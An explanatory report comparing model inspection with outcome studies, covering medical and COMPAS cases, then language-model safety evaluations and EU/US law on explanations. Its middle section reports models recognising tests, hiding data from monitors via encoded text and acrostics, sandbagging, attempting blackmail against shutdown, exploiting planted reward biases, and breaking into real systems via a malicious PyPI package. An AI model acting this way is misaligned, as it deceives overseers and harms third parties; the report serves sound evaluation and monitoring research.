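Inspecting a model can expose a dangerous pattern it has learned before anyone acts on its predictions, even if the pattern holds throughout the available data. Researchers who study outcomes can find that a model directs help or punishment to the wrong people even when it works exactly as designed. Two medical cases illustrate these strengths, and the dispute over COMPAS shows how much remains uncertain when researchers have outcomes but not the model's formula.

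### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

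The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken that treatment away from them.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is right about both past patients and test patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma in both groups went to intensive care. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the problem, and correcting the estimate to 20%, the risk at home, would make the model's test score worse.

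The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma variable, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant patients, who might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers therefore ruled out the networks for a planned clinical trial and chose readable models such as logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

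Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with a few two-variable terms to data on 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. Its plots showed the asthma pattern again and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions received earlier or more intensive care too. The plots can't confirm this because they show only what the model computes, so someone who knows how hospitals treat patients has to supply the reason.

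Caruana (2017) holds that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however well it scores on test data. The pneumonia case supports this rule but doesn't show that following it is enough. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but experts could easily miss a harmful pattern that looked plausible.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

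Many American health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial models to choose candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

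At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

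The model did not use race, and it predicted its target, the next year's medical spending, well. At the median score, black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so comparing predictions with costs would have revealed little wrong. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced barriers to care and trusted it less. Accurate cost predictions therefore made black patients look healthier than they were.

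Reading the formula would probably not have exposed this, because even a readable version would have shown earlier diagnoses and spending raising the predicted cost, as they should. Someone who knew the model predicted cost might have suspected a problem, but would have needed health records to measure it. But Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the gap only because they also knew the model's inputs and target, which outside researchers rarely know for a commercial system.

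They then trained three new models on the same variables with different targets. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's predictions.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
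| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Both figures come from existing records, so they don't show whether the change improved anyone's health.

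### COMPAS seen from outside

Northpointe keeps the formula for COMPAS secret, so journalists had to study its outcomes. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and used names and dates of birth to match defendants to later criminal records. They found errors in 3.75% of the matches in a sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any rating above "low" as high-risk.

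| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low-risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All rated high-risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica stressed the error rates in the second and fourth rows, while Northpointe stressed the similar precision in the last row. Chouldechova's identity helps explain this conflict. ProPublica replied that a score can work well for judges and still look very different to people it wrongly labels as future criminals. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

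According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, or the miss rate, which is calculated only from those who did, so the gap in error rates that ProPublica reported remains. It does change precision, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended, because precision depends on both groups. If ProPublica's overall error rates are right, correcting the share of reoffenders lowers precision from 61% to about 52%.

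ProPublica also ran a regression on the score itself, which adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a high-risk rating. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this result may come from a poor adjustment for age.

They tried to reconstruct part of the formula. Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum in which the score falls linearly with age and everything else, apart from age at first arrest, can only raise it. The lowest score at each age should then belong to people with no criminal record, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone. If the documentation were right, that edge would be straight, but it falls by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until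 50, and by 0.021 after that.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve and trained models to predict the rest of the score. Adding race reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

Age matters here because the median black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the published version uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker form of their objection still applies because both medians fall in the middle band. The regression treats everyone in that band as the same age, so it could have attributed some of the effect of youth to race.

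The reconstruction isn't conclusive either. Rudin and colleagues didn't have people's answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and these answers may be correlated with race. They acknowledge that only the score's designers could verify their hypotheses. Anyone with the formula could check directly how it uses age and those 22 answers.

Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin and colleagues give it as 137. Responding to another paper with the same figure, equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues' table lists 26 questionnaire items and two ages for each reoffending score. If clerks enter each of these 28 inputs wrongly 1% of the time, about a quarter of the scores would use at least one wrong input, compared with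 the 73% calculated earlier for 130 inputs. A single error can still matter, but one prisoner who was refused parole and found a mistake on his form couldn't show that it had affected his score.

Rudin's short rule list matches COMPAS in accuracy and has similar true and false positive rates on the Broward data. Even a rule that uses only age, predicting rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under, wrongly flags black defendants about ten percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for COMPAS is 21 points. The disparity therefore remains with readable rules, but people can see where it comes from and argue about whether a court should use age at all.

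### Outcomes that nobody observes

Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and people in jail are unlikely to be arrested again. Suppose the score flags 100 defendants and a judge detains the 50 who seem most dangerous. If 80% of those 50 would have reoffended if released, and 40% of the other 50 do reoffend, the score's true precision is 60%. An analyst who sees only the released defendants would estimate it at 40%.

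Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and lenders face it with rejected applicants. If a lender rejects 30% of applicants and 10% of those it approves default, the default rate for all applicants could be from 7%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 37%, if none would have.

An analyst can narrow this range by assuming that rejected applicants behave like accepted ones with the same file. That assumption fails if loan officers relied on something outside the file, such as an interview. A lender could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. This costs money, but it shows directly how such applicants behave.

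### One threshold, different outcome rates

Complete outcome data can also mislead. Economists look for discrimination with the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about different groups turn out to be justified. For example, if police searches of one group find contraband less often, the test suggests that officers searched that group on weaker evidence.

Suppose a court flags every defendant whose risk of reoffending is above 20%. Half the defendants in each group have a 5% risk. The other half have a 75% risk in group A and a 30% risk in group B. Among flagged defendants, 75% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. The outcome test would suggest that the court had a lower threshold for group B, although it used 20% for both. Among people who do not reoffend, the court flags 21% of group A and 42% of group B.

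This problem is known as infra-marginality. A threshold determines what happens to the marginal person, whose risk is close to 20%. The average covers everyone above the threshold, so it also depends on how far their risks exceed it.

The test can miss a real double standard for the same reason. Suppose a third of group C has a risk of 5%, a third 25% and a third 35%. If the court flags members of group C above 20% but members of group B only above 28%, then 30% of the flagged defendants in each group reoffend. The test finds no difference, even though the court is stricter with group C.

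Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing patients with the same score and swapping patients on either side of the threshold. Nobody can do that directly for a judge who never writes down a risk estimate. If a court follows a model, an inspector can read the threshold, but only outcomes can show whether an estimate of 20% means the same risk in both groups.

### What the formula leaves out

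Inspecting a model's formula does not show how people use its scores. In the hospital programme, doctors' responses to the score largely determined who enrolled, and 19.2% of the enrolled patients were black. Enrolling patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the model's bias.

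A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose certain patients have a 60% risk of an emergency admission, and the programme reduces it to 20%. Researchers who compared predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model had overestimated the risk. A new model trained on these outcomes would give such patients a risk of 20%, the hospital would stop enrolling them, and their risk would return to 60%. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, but here the model's own success causes it. Someone who inspected only the original formula would find nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used.

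Inspecting a model and studying its outcomes can both fail when the model predicts the wrong target. Arrests depend partly on where police look, so a formula that predicts arrests accurately may misjudge who commits crimes. An outcome study based on arrests has the same fault, because it counts anyone who wasn't arrested as not having reoffended. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use the COMPAS data to show that an algorithm performs well without accounting for such complexities of criminal justice. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect that cost was the wrong target because they could compare it with another measure, patients' health.

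### Which method to use when

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | What the model computes, including for people who are rare in the data | Access to a model that people can read or probe, and experts who recognise a harmful pattern |
| Outcome study | Accuracy and errors by group under past decisions | Outcomes for the relevant people, or a sound way to estimate the missing ones, and a measure that reflects what matters |
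| Randomised trial of deployment | The average effect of using the model in that setting | Enough cases, an ethical way to randomise, and later conditions similar to those in the trial |

It is sensible to check the target first, because a better model of the wrong quantity doesn't solve the problem. Experts should then check the input variables and the model's behaviour before anyone uses it. Test scores alone would not have exposed the two unsuitable variables in the heart study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, because those variables raised every model's scores.

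The next step is to compare outcomes between groups among people with the same score, using at least one measure other than the target. Researchers can then use outcome data and inspection together. With one threshold for everyone, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Inspecting the model's terms showed that sex acted partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, since other variables carried some of the same information. Adjusting the baseline for each sex as well reduced the gap to about one point, but outcome data showed that the difference in precision between men and women grew from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

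A randomised trial should come after these checks. Researchers could randomly choose which doctors or courts receive the score and compare what happens to their patients or defendants. This would measure the effects of how professionals respond to the score, which the other two methods can't predict. Whether the programme works best for the patients selected is a separate causal question. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Testing that would require randomly offering places to patients with different levels of need.

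The pneumonia case shows why inspection should come before a trial. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients in each group, including 100 with asthma, and the model sends home every asthma patient in its group. With the death rates assumed earlier, 20 of them would die instead of five, raising that group's overall death rate by 0.75 percentage points. If about 11% of patients die, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by about one point, so the trial could cause these 15 extra deaths without detecting the harm.

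Outcome studies should continue after deployment, and experts should inspect the model again whenever developers retrain it, because the new data will reflect decisions made with the old model.

The main unsolved problem is predicting what would happen to people if they were treated in ways that past practice avoided. Existing records can't directly show how many patients with asthma would die without intensive care, and hospitals can't ethically withhold it to find out. Developers therefore have to rely on medical knowledge and on assumptions that the available data can't fully test.

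## How are inspection and behavioural tests combined for large language models?

Developers can't wait for outcome data before they release a language model, so they rely mostly on behavioural tests. These tests have become weaker evidence because recent models often identify them as tests, and because the reasoning that models write out before acting is less informative than it used to be. Developers therefore also inspect models' activations. Inspection has exposed behaviour that an ordinary test missed, but many of its findings are tentative until an experiment confirms them.

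### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 5% if it recognises half of the test cases and 0.5% if it recognises 95% of them, although the model is just as dangerous in use.

Models now often recognise that they may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes tests that an outside group, Apollo Research, ran for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol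 had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that such low rates provide little evidence about Astra's alignment, given the model's awareness of testing and the three days available for the tests.

Anthropic also looks in a model's activations for awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how clearly the readings connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The score was 6 or higher for 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

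A simple way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1. In a task that invited cheating, adding one line about a benchmark lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is much weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than about Fable 5.1.

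### Less to read in the written reasoning

Developers use a second language model to monitor a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tests its monitors on tasks where it already knows whether a behaviour occurred, such as a hint changing the model's answer. A monitor's score is the share of cases with the behaviour that it detects, multiplied by the share of cases without the behaviour that it clears, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero.

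Monitors given only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, but it did not close in every case. On some health questions, information added by the testers shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of that information.

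Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. In a task where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to solve problems while following a rule, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model with this ability might be able to keep incriminating statements out of its reasoning. When the testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. They found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to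 tasks it can do without written reasoning. However, tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way has increased about tenfold.

Mythos 5.2 shows a similar trend, but Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a different problem. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's summary of that model's system card, Anthropic examined cases in which models continued an attempt to compromise research. Mythos Preview's output did not match its reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. A monitor can catch this mismatch only as long as the model writes out its reasoning.

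### Suppressing the recognition of a fake scenario

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds inspection to a behavioural test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the Jacobian lens, which shows words that an activation tends to make the model say, listed "leverage", "threat", "survival", "fake" and "fictional".

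With a behavioural test alone, the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and simulations. After this change, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. The 7% figure is not a forecast for real use, because removing vectors puts the network into a state that may never occur naturally, and the scenario was extreme.

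### Searching for an aim that someone planted

To test whether auditors can discover a model's hidden aim, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. Marks and colleagues trained one in 2025. It learned that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and learned to exploit these biases while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this aim in an "auditing game". The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from the game which mattered more.

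The workspace paper applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. At the start of the model's answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted aim. The older logit lens found neither word at the same positions, so detecting such an aim requires a good tool as well as access to activations.

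A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the first word of its reply. The lens showed no such signal on requests unrelated to programming, which fits the model's misbehaviour. But in both cases the researchers knew what they had planted, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "bias" in a list that mostly contained words like "chat" and "assistant".

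*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Some agents were given natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which consist of two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other is used to reconstruct the activation from that paragraph. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, which partly answers the question that the auditing game left open.

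Training does not directly reward an NLA for being faithful, so its paragraphs can still contain false statements as long as the second copy can rebuild the activation from the rest.

### Reconstructing an attack on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

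In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence of what the model believed, but withdrew that conclusion after investigators questioned the model at different points in the transcript, edited the transcript and reran the model from the edited point, and examined its activations.

When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of the task.

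The investigators then strengthened the evidence that the target was real, just as the model was about to commit to the upload. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went beyond the exercise in about 45% of reruns both with and without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attack.

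The activations were harder to interpret. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning referred to a simulated environment, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word, found words of doubt such as "probably" slightly more often than in a control (11.6% of positions versus 8.2%). Anthropic considers these results "inconclusive on their own". Some NLA descriptions also have an innocent reading. For example, "Building a justification for continuing" could simply summarise what the model was writing at that moment. The assessment therefore leaves open whether Mythos 5 represented the internet as real while writing the opposite.

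For another incident, the investigators asked an unreleased research model whether it would continue if its target were real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not but carried on anyway, and the NLA repeatedly indicated rationalisation in 10 of them. By comparison, the investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were only the remaining 15 answers, the comparison is weak, because a signal present in 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

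AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026, during tests that deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it was unsure when the model understood that its actions were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

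Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes a simulation. However, AISI's own tests of Astra, in OpenAI's system card, come with the caution that an attack reveals much less about what a model would do in reality if the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. Mythos 5 also claimed to be in a simulation when it was on the real internet, though, so a model's statement that nothing is real can't be enough to excuse what it does in a test.

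### Why a reading needs an intervention

The blackmail experiment is more convincing than the NLA readings from the PyPI incident because the researchers tested their interpretation by changing the model. If "fake" in the lens stood for recognition of a test, removing it should have made the model mention tests less often, and it did. The NLA readings show only that certain descriptions accompanied certain text. The audit scores for Mythos 5.2 have a similar limitation, since a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is weaker evidence than removing the awareness and seeing the choice change.

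An intervention also needs a control, since damaging a network almost anywhere can change its output. In the workspace paper, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It reported the concept in 54% of trials. Disabling the few attention components that seemed to relay such concepts between tokens lowered the rate to 9%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers did not lower it.

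So inspection and behavioural tests depend on each other. After altering a model, researchers still have to measure what it does, and they can only detect effects that their tests cover.

### What the release decisions of 2026 rested on

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite what it called a substantial decrease in how well monitors can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI said it did so because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions in its behavioural tests. In the largest comparison, both models redid the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

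This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. To check a different concern, OpenAI left out tasks where either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

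Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines evidence from experience with earlier models, the training process, the alignment assessment and the safeguards around the model. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of the incidents. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

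The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it but complained that such ratings come down to "vibes", since nobody has fixed in advance which results would change them. The outside evaluation, by the independent testing organisation METR (2026), covered only how well Mythos 5.2 can do AI research, which does not show how the model will use that ability. METR used ordinary access to the model and information that Anthropic supplied.

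### Unknown error rates on problems nobody planted

The main open question is how often these tools miss a real problem or report one that doesn't exist. Researchers know the correct answer when they plant a problem themselves, but planted problems may be unusually easy to find. For example, the model that cheated on programming tasks had first been trained on artificial documents about cheating. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" already appeared in the lens before the model had practised any cheating in reinforcement learning, so the lens may partly have detected the topic of the documents. Bad behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training might leave no such trace.

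Real incidents avoid this problem, but there are few of them. When Anthropic ran new monitors of written reasoning on its incidents, the monitors missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Another safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's products, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. With only three cases, the safeguard's true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

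False alarms matter just as much when real problems are rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains hidden deception, and a tool flags 80% of those and 4% of the others. In 100,000 transcripts, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 3,996, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, 44% of its alarms would be right. To measure that rate, developers would need many transcripts they know are free of hidden deception, but they have no independent way to establish that for a model that may conceal its reasoning.

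## Does the law ask for readable models or for acceptable outcomes?

None of the main US and EU laws on lending and hiring models requires a model to be readable. Some entitle people to reasons for a decision, others concern differences in results between groups, and guidance for banks covers how they build and check their models. US federal agencies have been abandoning the rules about outcomes since 2025, but lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit.

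### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending, entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to state the main reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must concern factors the lender actually used. Complicated models aren't exempt, so a lender can't lawfully use a model to reject people if it can't work out why the model rejects them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in 2026, but its summary in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) mentions no change to the notices that rejected applicants receive.

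For scorecards, the commentary describes two ways to find the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls are the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
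|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| FICO score | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Time in job | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Income | 15 | 18 | 20 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method picks the debt ratio (12 points short) and time in job (10 short). The second picks the FICO score (16 short) and the debt ratio (14 short). Both notices are lawful, so even a readable model doesn't determine a single set of reasons.

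For an opaque model, which has no points to compare, a lender can rank attributions such as SHAP values. For an additive model, SHAP values measured against all applicants equal the shortfalls in the second method. For other models, the attributions are harder to defend, and with the observational version of SHAP, the notice could even include a variable that the model doesn't use.

Even a true reason may not help the applicant much. The commentary lets a lender give "length of residence" as the reason without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so the notice need not show what to change. The notice also doesn't show how the model treats other people. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could have truthfully told every patient it passed over that their predicted costs were too low, without revealing the model's racial bias.

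### What an explanation must contain in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

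The court explained what the information must contain in 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, sets out the main points:

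- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.
- It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.
- A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in general.

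The company doesn't have to disclose the full algorithm either, according to a passage quoted in Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*.

A readable model is therefore neither necessary nor always sufficient to meet this standard. Publishing an additive model with dozens of curves could fail it, though publishing a short points card might be enough. A lender with an opaque model, such as one made of many decision trees, can also provide the comparison the court suggests by rerunning the model at different debt ratios and telling the applicant which ones would have led to approval.

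### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act has further requirements for high-risk systems, which include many models used in hiring and credit scoring. *Article 13* (European Commission) requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The developer's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, but they must cover its ability to explain an output only "where applicable". An opaque credit-scoring model with good documentation might therefore comply. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the act's preamble, goes further and calls for designs that let deployers understand how a system works, but recitals aren't binding on their own.

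*Article 86*, also in the Commission's edition, gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It can apply even if a person makes the final decision, if they base it on the system's output. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it may add little to the GDPR, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

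Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

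The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* contains no such postponement for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the amending regulation also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exemption covers every hiring and credit system now in use, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it probably gives nobody an enforceable right before December 2027.

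### Comparing selection rates

US law has long recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying one rule to everyone that excludes a much larger share of one group without sufficient justification. For hiring, federal agencies published guidelines in 1978 with a rule of thumb for the second kind, known as the four-fifths rule. It uses the ratio

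impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a screening model accepts 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 30%/50% = 0.6. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of disparate impact, so the model would have to accept at least 40 women to reach that threshold.

Even if the ratio shows a disparity, an employer can defend the practice under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. Such an alternative is more likely to exist when the Rashomon set is large, since some equally accurate model may have a smaller disparity.

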